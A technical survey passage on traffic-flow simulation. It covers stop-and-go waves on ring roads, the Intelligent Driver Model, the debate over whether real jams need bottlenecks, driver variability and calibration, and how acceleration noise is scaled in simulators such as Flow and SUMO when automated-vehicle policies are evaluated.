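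Real disturbances do not grow quite as this theory predicts. In *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014) sent 25 cars along a 3.2 km suburban road section in Hefei, China, with the front driver holding a constant speed and no overtaking. Speed swings grew towards the back of the line, where they exceeded 20 km/h, and some of the rear cars occasionally stopped behind a leader doing about 15 km/h. If each car enlarged the swing by a fixed percentage, the growth would get steeper along the line, as it did in simulations with the IDM and three other models. Among the real cars, the swings grew by roughly the same amount from car to car behind slow leaders, and the growth levelled off behind faster ones.

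The drivers also did not keep a fixed gap at a given speed. One car's gap varied between 15 and 40 m while it travelled at about 41 km/h. Jiang and colleagues suggest that drivers either do not react to changes in the gap within some range or change the gap they want. The waves in real traffic may therefore come partly from random variation. Korbmacher and colleagues show that large enough random errors can produce waves even in a model that meets the stability condition.

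### Uniform flow and the wave as reference points

A ring of identical IDM drivers has two long-run states. In *uniform flow*, all the cars drive at 4.82 m/s with equal gaps. This state is unstable, so a small disturbance drives traffic away from it. In the other state, a wave travels round the ring indefinitely, and each car repeats the same cycle of slowing and speeding up. This state is stable, meaning that traffic returns to it after a disturbance. The average speed is lower than in uniform flow, and it also fell in the 2008 experiment once the wave had formed.

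Wu and colleagues judge a driving policy against these two states. The lower limit is the wave, which is the all-human baseline. The upper limit is uniform flow, the best that the modelled human drivers could do if nobody disturbed them. A policy that brings the ring close to 4.82 m/s has removed nearly all the delay caused by the wave.

Neither limit is strict once a car is automated, and Wu and colleagues call them close approximations. The upper limit assumes that every car keeps the gap that the IDM prescribes. If the automated vehicle followed only 2 m behind the car in front, the other 21 cars would each have a gap of 7.05 m and could circulate at about 5.04 m/s. The policy would appear to beat the limit by about 5%, but only by driving with a time gap of 0.4 s. A speed above uniform flow is therefore a reason to check the automated vehicle's gap.

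### What a wave demands of a driving policy

An automated vehicle faces the same problem each time it passes through a stop-and-go wave. The car ahead slows and the gap closes, then the car ahead pulls away and the gap opens again. On the 260 m ring, each car passes through the wave about every 26 seconds while the wave is small, or 11 times in five minutes.

Speeds can be high for such short gaps. In *Characterizing and distinguishing free and jammed traffic flows*, Tadaki (2016) found that smooth traffic in the Nagoya runs travelled at about 8 m/s. In runs with a fully developed jam, speeds formed two groups, one for cars inside the jam and one for cars outside it, and in some of these runs the slower group was at a standstill. A driver who reaches 40 km/h while catching up, as some did in 2008, needs 41 m to stop at the IDM's comfortable deceleration of 1.5 m/s². A policy therefore has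 to use the closing speed as well as the gap, or it will brake late.

An opening gap is harder to deal with. If the policy speeds up to close it, the automated vehicle reaches the back of the jam sooner and faster, brakes harder and passes the wave on. If the policy leaves the gap open, the vehicle has room to slow gently, and a single car can damp a wave this way. The policy cannot rely on waves arriving at regular intervals, because in some Nagoya runs the jams faded and formed again, and one of those runs had two jams at once, about seven cars apart.

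Waves on motorways are much longer than the ring allows. *Three-phase traffic theory and two-phase models with a fundamental diagram* (Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, 2010) gives typical periods of 4 to 60 minutes and lengths of 1 to 15 km. A motorway driver may have a long stretch of steady traffic between waves, so the ring tests a policy's response to waves far more often than a motorway would.

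Motorway waves are also less regular than a single wave circling a ring, which does not lengthen, merge or split. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves*, used cameras to track waves along 6.75 km of Interstate 24 in Tennessee for 47 hours. On one November day they counted 61 separate regions of traffic below 15 mph (24 km/h) in the innermost lane alone. Most waves travelled backwards at a steady 18 to 21 km/h, but their backs moved slightly faster than their fronts, so the jams lengthened. Many also merged and split.

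### Do real jams need a bottleneck?

The ring experiments show that a jam can form without a *bottleneck*, a place such as a slip road or a hill where the road can carry fewer cars. Researchers disagree about whether jams on real roads ever form this way. Some physicists think a bottleneck only triggers an instability that the density of traffic has already created, while many traffic engineers think the bottleneck causes the jam.

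In *Possible explanations of phase transitions in highway traffic*, Daganzo, Cassidy and Bertini (1999) defend the engineers' view, concluding that unstable traffic is the result of queues and not their cause. They re-examined German motorway data in which two other researchers had seen free-flowing traffic break down at random. One breakdown had begun beside a merge and another beside an exit, and both resembled North American cases with a clear cause. On the Queen Elizabeth Way in Toronto, a queue formed just after the traffic passing a merge had reached 6,970 vehicles per hour for 12.5 minutes. The flow out of the queue then averaged 6,470 vehicles per hour. On Interstate 880 in California, an exit ramp filled up and the queue spread sideways until it blocked every regular lane, though the lanes further back were well below capacity.

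Later German data support the same conclusion. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing cite a study of about 400 congestion patterns on the A5 motorway, none of which clearly lacked a bottleneck. They also explain why drivers so often think a jam has no cause. A wave that starts at a junction and travels backwards at 15 to 20 km/h is 15 to 20 km away an hour later, and drivers who meet it there see only open road when they come out. The study is strong evidence that bottlenecks are involved in most jams, but weaker evidence that they are necessary, because a busy motorway has so many junctions and slopes that there is nearly always one somewhere ahead.

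The physicists' evidence comes from experiments without a bottleneck. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, disturbances also grew along a line of cars on an open road, but the slow front car affected the others as a moving bottleneck would. Ring-track experiments avoid this problem, but researchers set the density by choosing how many cars to put on the track. On a motorway, something has to pack the cars together first, usually a bottleneck. Ji and colleagues judge that there is still too little data from real roads to settle statistically how waves begin.

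The two sides agree on much of what happens next. Daganzo and colleagues accept that traffic can flow fairly smoothly through a bottleneck and be unstable behind it. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing describe small disturbances behind bottlenecks of moderate strength that grow as they travel backwards, and string instability explains this growth. The ring therefore reproduces the traffic in a queue better than it reproduces the start of one. A policy that removes the wave from a ring might smooth the queue behind the Toronto merge, but the ring cannot show whether the policy would delay the breakdown or raise the flow above 6,470 vehicles per hour.

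## How simulated drivers are made to differ

So far, every human-driven vehicle on the ring has had the same constants. Real drivers differ from one another, so one may habitually follow at half a second and another at two seconds. Each driver also varies during a trip, following closely for a while and then dropping back. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, Kesting and Treiber (2008) call the differences between drivers inter-driver variability and the changes within one driver intra-driver variability. They fitted the IDM and a second model to three recorded drives, and both kinds of variability explained a large part of the mismatch between simulation and recording.

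A simulator represents lasting differences between drivers by giving each one its own parameters, fixed for the whole run. To represent changes within one driver, it has to vary something during the run. *A Generative Car-following Model Conditioned On Driving Styles* (2021) varies each driver's IDM parameters over time, while many tests add random noise to the acceleration instead.

The two kinds of variation place different demands on a driving policy. If the driver behind has closed up to 5 m twice and keeps the same constants, it will probably do so again, and a policy with memory can anticipate this. A policy that reacts only to the current speeds and gap, as the ring controller does, responds to every driver by the same rule.

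### Ways to vary the drivers

The simplest way to make simulated drivers differ is to vary only their desired speed. In SUMO, each vehicle has a *speed factor*, which the simulator multiplies by the speed limit to get the driver's desired speed on an empty road. The default for cars is `normc(1,0.1,0.2,2)`, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, cut off at 0.2 and 2. According to SUMO's documentation, about 95% of cars have a desired speed between 80% and 120% of the limit, or 24 to 36 m/s where the limit is 30 m/s. The default standard deviation for trucks is 0.05.

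Before version 1.0.0, the default deviation was zero, so all drivers in a study had the same desired speed unless its authors changed the setting. In newer versions, desired speeds vary by default.

A researcher can also draw all the IDM constants for each driver from distributions. *Enhancing SUMO simulator for simulation based testing and validation of autonomous vehicles* (2021) estimates such distributions from everyday driving recorded in an American field trial. Alternatively, the researcher can define a few named classes, typically cautious, normal and aggressive, and choose each one's share of the traffic. Classes are easy to report and to vary, but all drivers within a class are identical, and readers need to see a class's constants to know how it drives.

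Vehicle types add physical differences. For example, a truck is longer than a car and accelerates more slowly. SUMO can pick each vehicle's type at random from a list. A simulator can also give different road users different rules of behaviour. In the training simulator that *DriveZero* (2026) describes, most background vehicles follow an approximation of the IDM, a few may follow a rule for braking in front of another vehicle, and pedestrians repeat their recorded paths. The policy in training can also drive some of the background vehicles, but this brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark.

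### What unequal desired speeds do

On a single lane nobody can pass, so faster drivers end up behind slower ones. A car leads a platoon only if its driver wants to go slower than every driver ahead. The chance of that is one in a hundred for the hundredth car in a line. Adding up the chances for all 100 cars gives about 5.2, so on a long enough road they form roughly five platoons, whatever the spread of desired speeds.

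The spread of desired speeds determines how quickly platoons form. A driver who wants to travel at 33 m/s takes 50 seconds to catch one 300 m ahead who wants to travel at 27 m/s. With a tenth of that difference in speed, it takes more than eight minutes. On a road of limited length, a wider spread therefore produces more platoons, as PTV Group notes in *Using desired speed distributions*, part of the manual for the Vissim simulator.

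Desired speeds hardly matter in the dense traffic of the 22-car ring, because drivers circulate at 4.82 m/s, far below the speeds they want. Lowering one driver's desired speed from 30 to 24 m/s changes that driver's steady gap by about 3 mm. Varying only the speed factor on this ring therefore produces drivers who behave almost identically.

With several lanes, unequal speeds cause overtaking, which causes cut-ins. Unequal speeds also create *moving bottlenecks*, slow vehicles that restrict the traffic behind them as they travel. For example, a 16 m truck doing 23 m/s might overtake another 16 m truck doing 22 m/s, pulling out 24 m behind it and returning 24 m ahead. The faster truck has to gain 80 m at 1 m/s, which takes 80 seconds and 1.8 km of road. On a road with two lanes in each direction, vehicles behind cannot pass during that time.

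When simulated drivers have different desired speeds, the automated vehicle has to decide when to pass, a decision that rarely comes up if they all want the same speed. If it is stuck behind a car doing 24 m/s, it can stay there and lose time, or move left in front of someone faster. With IDM drivers and the common constants, a driver already doing the desired 30 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², the usual MOBIL limit, if a car also doing 30 m/s moves in 16 m ahead. If the driver behind is doing a desired 36 m/s and the automated vehicle 24 m/s, the same braking occurs at 107 m. Much of that distance arises because the IDM tends to overreact to cut-ins. Braking at a comfortable 1.5 m/s² would remove the 12 m/s difference in 48 m. Even without this overreaction, a policy that judges gaps by distance alone will get many of these decisions wrong.

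### Unequal time gaps on the ring

Time gaps matter much more than desired speeds on the ring. The 22 cars have 150 m of gaps to share. At low speed each IDM driver needs about s₀ + vT, so with a minimum gap of 2 m and a time gap of 1 s for everyone,

22 × 2 + 22 × 1 × v = 150, which gives v = 4.82 m/s.

If half the drivers keep 0.8 s and the other half 1.6 s, the sum becomes

22 × 2 + 11 × 0.8 × v + 11 × 1.6 × v = 150, which gives v ≈ 4.0 m/s.

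The drivers with short time gaps now have 5.2 m in front of them and the others 8.4 m, but all 22 cars circulate at the same speed.

The speed falls by 17% because the average time gap has risen from 1.0 to 1.2 s. The spread in time gaps does not affect the speed. Eleven drivers with a 0.8 s gap and eleven with a 1.2 s gap would circulate at 4.82 m/s, the same speed as 22 drivers with a 1.0 s gap.

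The mix also changes how fast a stop-and-go wave grows. With everyone at 1 s, a small wave round the whole ring grows by about 2% per second. With the 0.8 and 1.6 s drivers it grows by about 1.0% per second, and with everyone at 1.2 s by about 1.2%, so most of the reduction again comes from the longer average. The order of the drivers makes no difference while the wave is small. The slightly slower growth with mixed drivers than with everyone at 1.2 s agrees in direction with earlier work cited by Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026) in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*. That earlier work found that treating varied drivers as identical can make traffic look more unstable than it is.

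This affects scoring, because the uniform speed is the usual upper limit for a policy on the ring. A policy that reached 4.0 m/s with the mixed drivers would have reached the limit for those drivers, but it would score only 83% against the limit for identical drivers. With random time gaps, the limit changes from run to run. If the time gaps average 1 s with a standard deviation of 0.33 s, the average over 22 drivers has a standard deviation of about 0.07 s, and the uniform speed is between 4.5 and 5.2 m/s in about two-thirds of the draws. Researchers should therefore calculate the limit for each set of drivers and run the baseline with the same set.

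### Fitting the constants to recorded driving

Researchers find realistic constants by fitting the model to recordings of one vehicle following another. *Modeling car-following behavior on urban expressways in Shanghai* (2018), for example, used 50 stretches of following from each of 42 drivers whose cars carried radar, 863 minutes in all.

The simulated driver starts at the recorded speed and gap, behind a leader that repeats its recorded motion. The computer tries a set of constants, simulates the follower in steps of 0.1 s, and compares the simulated spacing with the recorded spacing. A genetic algorithm searches for the set with the smallest error by keeping the best sets, combining them and making small random changes. Sets that cause a crash get a large penalty, because none of the real drivers crashed. The study fitted each driver on 40 stretches, tested the result on the other ten,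 and repeated this until every stretch had been used for testing.

| IDM constant | Common value in tests | Shanghai average | Shanghai 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed | 30 m/s | 29.3 m/s | 20.6 to 41.7 m/s |
| Time gap | 1.0 s | 0.88 s | 0.36 to 1.43 s |
| Maximum acceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² | 0.50 to 1.32 m/s² |
| Comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² | 0.82 m/s² | 0.12 to 2.36 m/s² |
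| Minimum gap | 2 m | 1.56 m | 0.10 to 3.42 m |

Some of the wide spread comes from the method. The highest desired speed and the lowest minimum gap in the table are the limits that the study set for its search, so wider limits would have produced more extreme values. The time gaps are more believable, and their fourfold range suggests that a test in which every driver keeps a 1 s time gap leaves out much of the behavior a policy will encounter.

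The study also simulated each driver with every other driver's constants. The average spacing error was 31%, compared with 19% for a driver's own constants, and five collisions occurred. Drivers therefore differ in lasting ways, but part of the 19% error comes from changes within each driver. *Calibrating the Local and Platoon Dynamics of Car-following Models* (2016) found a similar pattern in American recordings. For the IDM and one other model, the errors were 8.3 to 12.5% when each model was fitted to one follower at a time, and 12.8 to 32.4% when one set of constants had to fit several drivers in a line.

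Kujanpää, Baimukashev and colleagues (2024) got less encouraging results in *Challenges of Data-Driven Simulation of Diverse and Consistent Human Driving Behaviors*. They fitted the IDM to thousands of drivers in NGSIM, a set of American video recordings of traffic. Constants fitted to each driver did better than shared ones, but both reproduced the recorded speeds poorly. The recordings may be part of the reason, since the researchers acknowledge that NGSIM may contain errors from the video processing.

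Constants can also be wrong because the recording lacks the relevant situation. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (Zhang and Sun, 2022) used ten cars and ten trucks filmed by drone in stop-and-go traffic on German motorways. The shared fit for the cars gives a desired speed of 14.5 m/s (52 km/h), which is too low for a motorway, because nobody in the recordings had room to go faster. For one car driver, the desired speed ranged from 15.6 to 29.6 m/s across four versions of the fit, while the time gap stayed between 2.5 and 2.8 s. A researcher could safely use that driver's time gap, but would have to take a desired speed from recordings of free-flowing traffic.

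When Zhang and Sun fitted one set of constants to all the cars, the unexplained part of the acceleration had a standard deviation of 0.31 m/s². The standard deviation fell to about 0.20 m/s² when each driver had individual constants drawn from a common distribution. The larger error treats lasting differences between drivers as random, so a simulation that uses it with varied drivers includes some of the variation twice.

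### Drivers who do not exist

After fitting many drivers, researchers often summarise each constant by its own distribution and draw from each separately. This can produce combinations that no real driver has. In slow traffic, a fit mainly determines the sum s₀ + vT, so a larger minimum gap s₀ tends to go with a shorter time gap T. Zhang and Sun's shared fits show this pattern, with 2.9 m and 1.01 s for cars, and 4.3 m and 0.53 s for trucks. At 5 m/s, these give gaps of about 8.0 m and 7.0 m.

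Drawing the minimum gap and the time gap independently can pair the cars' minimum gap with the trucks' time gap, which gives a gap of 5.6 m, or the reverse, which gives 9.4 m. Some simulated drivers then follow more closely than either fitted group, and others hang back further. A policy may then fail against a driver who is only an artifact of the sampling. The simplest fix is to pick a fitted driver at random and use all five of that driver's constants. Drawing from a joint distribution also works if the distribution has the right shape.

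Differences between drivers may not follow a bell curve. Kujanpää and colleagues found that drivers' average accelerations on two city streets seemed to form more than one cluster, which they took as a sign of distinct driving styles. Lyu and colleagues also found two clusters, in the comfortable braking of human drivers following other human drivers, but linked them to the different driving environments in two of their datasets. They conclude that fitted constants describe the driver and the road together. An "aggressive" cluster may therefore partly reflect a busy street, in which case a simulation that used it on a motorway would misrepresent aggressive drivers there.

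### A test that varies the mix

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, vary the mix of drivers. Their method, UAMP, estimates how likely each nearby human driver is to hold speed, accelerate, brake or change lane to either side. It treats a prediction as more uncertain when the probabilities are spread more evenly, and it gives closer vehicles more weight. In training, it assumes the worst outcome among all predictions within that margin of uncertainty, so the policy should drive more cautiously when other drivers are hard to predict.

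The tests run in SUMO on roads with two, three and four lanes. They use traffic levels of 800, 1,200 and 1,600 vehicles per hour and include 5, 10 or 20 automated vehicles, all with the same policy. Cheng and colleagues model the human drivers with the IDM and assign each to one of three classes. The class descriptions use σ, SUMO's setting for driver imperfection.

| Driver class | σ | Minimum gap | Balanced mix | Aggressive mix | Cautious mix |
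|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.8 | 1.6 m | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 2.0 m | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Cautious | 0.25 | 2.6 m | 20% | 10% | 60% |

These classes may barely differ. SUMO's documentation lists σ as a setting for the Krauss model and two other models, but not for the IDM. If σ has no effect in the IDM, the classes differ only in their minimum gap. At 15 m/s, an aggressive driver would then keep about 17 m from the car ahead and a cautious one about 18 m. The range of time gaps measured in Shanghai would produce differences of about 16 m at that speed. If σ does work as in the Krauss model, it would make the aggressive drivers slower on average.

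The scores on the three-lane road changed greatly with the mix. The comparison includes MVCM, a rule-based car-following model, and rMAPPO, a learned policy that does not predict other drivers' intentions. Travel time is measured in simulation steps, and a higher acceleration score means a rougher ride.

| Mix | Travel time: MVCM | Travel time: rMAPPO | Travel time: UAMP | Acceleration: MVCM | Acceleration: rMAPPO | Acceleration: UAMP |
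|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14.6 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Balanced | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Aggressive | 19.5 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 1.04 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

UAMP gave the smoothest ride in every traffic mix, but its ranking by travel time depended on the mix. It was the fastest of the three in cautious and balanced traffic and the slowest in aggressive traffic, so a test with only the balanced mix would have missed the change in ranking. A policy that plans for the worst would be expected to give up speed among unpredictable drivers.

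The sizes of the changes are harder to trust. UAMP's travel time rose by 83% from the cautious to the aggressive mix, and a half-metre difference in the average minimum gap can hardly explain that. Either σ did affect the drivers, or something else changed between the runs. All three methods were also slower in light traffic than in medium traffic, the opposite of what one would expect. In the paper's main comparison, UAMP took 31.6 steps on the three-lane road, more than twice its time in the balanced mix.

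In that main comparison, UAMP completed every run on all three roads without a collision. Cheng and colleagues do not give collision figures for each driver mix separately, so the experiment does not show whether aggressive traffic made any of the policies less safe.

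## How random noise is added to a driver's acceleration

Many simulators represent a driver's variation from moment to moment by adding a random term to the acceleration:

dv/dt = f(s, v, v_lead) + ξ(t)

Here f is the driver model, such as the IDM, and ξ(t) is the acceleration noise. In the simplest version, *white noise*, the noise at one moment is unrelated to the noise a moment later, and each driver's noise is independent of other drivers'. Treiber and Kesting (2017), in *The Intelligent Driver Model with Stochasticity*, measure the noise strength by the intensity Q and give 0.2 m²/s³ as a typical value.

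If the driver model contributed no acceleration, the variance of a driver's speed after a time t would be Qt. With Q = 0.2, the variance after one second would be 0.2 m²/s², which is a standard deviation of 0.45 m/s. After ten seconds, the standard deviation would be 1.4 m/s. It grows with the square root of time because the random changes in speed partly cancel.

The driver model counteracts random drift in speed, because a driver who has drifted too fast finds the gap shrinking and brakes. Behind a car holding a steady speed, the speed variance levels off at about Q/(2|f_v|), where Q is the noise strength and f_v is the slope that measures how strongly drivers respond to their own speed. For the common IDM values on the 22-car ring, f_v is −0.87 per second, so with Q = 0.2 the first follower's speed varies by about 0.34 m/s and its gap by about 0.6 m. Followers further back vary more, because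 they also react to the fluctuations of the cars in front.

### The time step

A simulator cannot draw noise continuously. At each step of length Δt it draws one random acceleration and holds it until the next step. That draw changes the speed by the random acceleration times Δt, so the variance it adds to the speed is the acceleration variance times Δt². There are 1/Δt steps in a second, which makes the variance added per second equal to the acceleration variance times Δt. This has to equal Q, so

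variance of each random acceleration = Q / Δt

With Q = 0.2, the draws need a variance of 0.2 m²/s⁴ at steps of 1 s, 2 at 0.1 s and 20 at 0.01 s. If a researcher sets the variance to 2 for a 0.1 s step and later shortens the step to 0.01 s for accuracy without rescaling the variance, Q falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and most of the noise is gone. Lengthening the step to 0.5 s instead raises Q to 1.

Adding the noise directly to the speed avoids dividing by the time step Δt. The random speed change per step is then √(QΔt) times a standard normal draw. *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic* (Dufour, Nicolas and colleagues, 2025) uses this method with steps of 0.001 s and a noise strength σ equal to √Q.

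Even correctly scaled white noise makes the acceleration rough. At 0.1 s steps and Q = 0.2, each random acceleration has a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s², and in nearly half the steps the random part alone is larger in magnitude than the IDM's maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². Each draw changes the speed by only about 0.14 m/s, so the speed is much smoother than the acceleration. But a policy that reacts to the leader's acceleration will still be reacting to jumps that no real car makes.

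When noise pushes a stationary car backwards, simulators reset its negative speed to zero, but they keep the forward pushes, so a car in a queue creeps towards the one ahead. Dufour and colleagues fade out the noise below 0.1 m/s to limit collisions.

### How much noise is in the Flow ring

Wu and colleagues give two different distributions for the noise. Their table of IDM constants lists N(0,2), a normal distribution with mean zero. Their description of the ring experiment gives N(0,0.2), which they say was calibrated to earlier work by Treiber and co-authors. In both, the second number could be a variance, as is usual in print, or a standard deviation, as in most programming libraries. The simulation step is 0.1 s.

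Wu and colleagues also released their software, Flow. It draws a normal random number, multiplies it by the square root of the time step Δt, and adds the result to the acceleration. It should divide by the square root instead, because the simulator multiplies the acceleration by Δt when it updates the speed. As the code stands, a noise setting x gives Q = x²Δt², which is 100 times smaller than x² at 0.1 s steps. A comment in the code calls the setting a variance, but the code uses it as a standard deviation, and Flow's reference documentation also describes it that way.

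For each reading, the last column of the table estimates the size of the wave after 75 seconds, measured as the typical largest departure from the average speed. The IDM drives all 22 cars for those 75 seconds at the start of the paper's 300-second episodes. The estimate assumes that noise keeps adding to a single wave around a 260 m ring while the wave grows by 2% per second.

| Reading | Variance of each draw (m²/s⁴) | Q (m²/s³) | Wave after 75 s |
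|---|---|---|---|
| 2 as a variance | 2 | 0.2 | 2.1 m/s |
| 2 as a standard deviation | 4 | 0.4 | 3.0 m/s |
| 0.2 as a variance | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.2 as a standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.3 m/s |
| Flow code, setting of 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.0 m/s |
| Flow code, setting of 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.1 m/s |

The first row fits best. A variance of 2 at 0.1 s steps corresponds to Q = 0.2, the typical value in Treiber and Kesting's paper. The two printed numbers then describe the same noise, as the variance of each draw in the table and as Q in the text. This much noise also produces a substantial wave within 75 seconds, which is the stated purpose of the warm-up.

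The code, however, produces far weaker noise with either number. With a setting of 0.2, Q is 500 times too small, and the wave takes about two and a half minutes longer to reach a given size. *New inflow*, a proposed change to Flow on GitHub, shows the same line without the square root, so the amount of noise may also depend on the version. Getting Q = 0.2 from the code with the square root, at 0.1 s steps, requires a noise setting of about 4.5.

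### Noise, instability and action points

Treiber and Kesting wanted to know how much of the oscillation in real traffic comes from noise. They built a model with three possible sources of oscillation that they could switch on one at a time.

One source of variation is string instability, controlled through the IDM's maximum acceleration. Another is white noise, controlled by Q. The third is the *action point*, which represents a driver who ignores small changes. The driver holds a constant acceleration until the formula's value differs from its value at the last change by more than a threshold, then switches to the new value. The simulator redraws the threshold after each change, uniformly between zero and a maximum step. The resulting accelerations stay constant for irregular periods of roughly 1 to 20 seconds, which agrees with observations of real drivers.

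Treiber and Kesting compared the sources with a Chinese experiment in which a platoon of cars followed a leader doing 30 km/h. The variation in speed increased from car to car, but by less and less towards the back, a pattern they call concave growth. For each source, they looked for the setting that best matched the speed variation of every car in the platoon over ten simulated runs.

| Source switched on | Best-fitting setting | Match with the experiment |
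|---|---|---|
| String instability | Maximum acceleration 0.5 m/s² | Growth steepens towards the back instead of flattening |
| White noise | Q = 0.32 m²/s³ | Right shape and nearly the right size, but too much variation in the first cars |
| Action points | Maximum step 1.2 m/s² | Slightly better than white noise, including the first cars |

With instability alone, the best-fitting maximum acceleration was also unrealistically low and gave unrealistic results in longer platoons. Nothing happened without some noise on the leader, because an unstable line of cars needs a disturbance to amplify.

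If a swing grows by a fixed percentage at each car, the curve steepens along the line, as in the simulations of the Hefei experiment. If every car instead passes the swing on unchanged and adds its own independent noise, the variances add up, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of cars. The 16th follower's standard deviation would then be four times the first's.

Noise alone does not produce realistic oscillations in very stable traffic, because each car damps the swing it receives and the variation stops growing after a few cars. Treiber and Kesting got their best results at the edge of instability, which they put at a maximum acceleration of 1.25 m/s² for their constants. The stability criterion gives a threshold of about 1.95 m/s² for the same constants at 30 km/h, so by this calculation their fitted traffic was mildly unstable, with the worst swings growing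 by about 2% per car. This still fits their conclusion that traffic must be marginally stable or mildly unstable for noise or action points to produce realistic oscillations.

The result does not depend much on the IDM. A different car-following model gave a similar fit with Q = 0.25. A model that adds noise only when the car ahead is not holding the driver back needed Q = 1.05, because its noise is off much of the time. When Treiber and Kesting made the noise act all the time, the value dropped to 0.2. A value of Q from one model therefore can't be used in another without checking when the noise acts.

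Noise also affects stable traffic. On a simulated 10 km ring where the cars' maximum acceleration was above the threshold, noise produced speed variations that travelled backwards through the traffic at about 0.6 cars per second, essentially the same rate as fully developed waves. The variations were larger when the traffic was closer to the threshold. Bands of slower traffic moving backwards in a simulation are therefore not enough to conclude that the model is unstable.

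At low speeds, noise can cause stop-and-go waves in traffic that would otherwise be stable. Treiber and Kesting changed the IDM constants to suit cyclists, with a desired speed of 4 m/s and a time gap of 0.6 s, and compared the simulation with an experiment on a 140 m ring. Without noise, any initial disturbance died away. With noise of Q = 0.4, full stop-and-go waves formed and looked much like those recorded in the experiment.

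### Can noise alone jam cars?

Dufour and colleagues disagree that traffic must be near instability for noise to cause stop-and-go waves. In their car-following model, drivers adjust their time gap towards a desired value. The model is stable against small disturbances whatever its constants. With 22 cars on a 231 m ring, weak noise produced only small variations in the gaps, but stop-and-go waves appeared abruptly once the noise exceeded about σ = 0.56, or Q = 0.31.

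Once a wave had formed, it survived when the noise fell somewhat below the threshold, but the traffic smoothed out again when the noise became much weaker. The noise therefore sustains the wave as well as triggering it. Dufour and colleagues compare this to a rigid pendulum that can balance upside down as long as its pivot keeps shaking. Strong noise keeps pushing the cars into conditions far from uniform flow, where drivers respond differently, so the slopes that determine string stability no longer predict how the traffic behaves.

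In two models whose drivers respond almost linearly, however, more noise only increased the variation. The IDM was in between. With maximum acceleration and comfortable braking both set to 2 m/s², its gaps became more uneven around Q = 0.25, but without the abrupt jump.

The main evidence for Dufour and colleagues' view is the timing of real waves. In one ring experiment a wave emerged after about 150 seconds, and in another after about 320. They argue that such irregular delays do not fit a disturbance that grows steadily from the start. Delays also varied widely in their model, which they ran 10,000 times at each noise level, and the experimental range corresponded to Q between about 0.36 and 0.49.

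The argument is suggestive but not conclusive. A simulated ring road with noisy IDM drivers also produces waves at irregular times, because chance decides how large the first disturbance is. With commonly used constants, this alone spreads the arrival time by about half a minute. The arrival times in the two experiments differ by almost three minutes, but differences between the drivers could explain part of that gap. Dufour and colleagues accept that observing the traffic as a whole cannot separate the mechanisms, and they plan virtual-reality experiments that vary the possible causes one by one.

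Uniform flow is unstable on the common IDM ring, so a wave starts to regrow as soon as the automated vehicle stops damping it. In Dufour and colleagues' model, uniform flow is stable against small disturbances, so traffic may stay smooth for minutes after a policy clears a wave, with no further help. A policy that clears a jam and then drives like everyone else could therefore appear successful in that model but fail on the IDM ring.

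### Noise that persists

White noise is independent from one moment to the next, but a driver who is accelerating a little too hard now will probably still be doing so a second later. Zhang, Wang and Sun (2023), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression*, fitted the IDM to German motorway recordings and looked at the *residual*, the difference between each driver's real acceleration and the one the formula gives. The residual kept the same sign for up to about 5 seconds and then tended to reverse over the next 5, as drivers made up for having accelerated too much or too little.

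Two common methods produce noise that is correlated over time. An *autoregressive* process computes the residual at each step from its recent values plus a small new random term. With one past value, this is the discrete-time version of the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists use for noise whose correlation fades exponentially as the time between two moments grows. A *Gaussian process* specifies how strongly the residuals at any two moments are correlated, depending on the time between them.

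Zhang, Wang and Sun compared white noise with a Gaussian process and an autoregressive process by simulating drivers for 5 seconds and scoring the whole range of predicted gaps against the real gap. The average error was 0.39 m with white noise, 0.31 m with the Gaussian process and 0.22 m with the autoregressive process, which used the last five values, or one second of driving. The Gaussian process did reasonably well for about 4 seconds, after which its advantage over white noise mostly disappeared.

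Persistence also changes how much noise a simulation contains. The white-noise fit had a standard deviation of 0.24 m/s² at steps of 0.2 s, which gives Q = 0.012, far below Treiber and Kesting's 0.2. The Gaussian-process fit had a slightly smaller standard deviation, 0.20 m/s², and a memory of 1.44 seconds. Random accelerations that last longer cancel each other less, so over a long time this noise spreads the speed as much as white noise with Q of about 0.15. The autoregressive fits imply values from 0.04 to 0.6, depending on how many past values they use, so these recordings give only a rough estimate of the slow part of the noise. A simulation that takes its standard deviation from a fit like the Gaussian-process one but draws the noise independently at each step will lose most of the drivers' real unsteadiness.

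*Motivation & Models*, a page that accompanies an online simulator of these noise models, describes white noise as causing fine jitter with little effect on traffic flow, and persistent noise of the same variance as causing lasting stop-and-go waves. The simulator's comparison page, *How does noise change car-following?*, shows the difference on three rings side by side. This seems to conflict with the other studies, but noise with the same variance and a longer memory has a much higher Q. Part of the difference therefore comes from the amount of noise rather than its memory, and a comparison that matched Q would be fairer.

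Korbmacher and colleagues found that both white and persistent noise produced waves when strong enough, and concluded that the type of noise was not the main factor. That is probably right about whether a wave forms, but the type matters more for the traffic the automated vehicle encounters. Persistent noise makes the speed of the car ahead drift for several seconds, as a real driver's might, while white noise makes it jitter.

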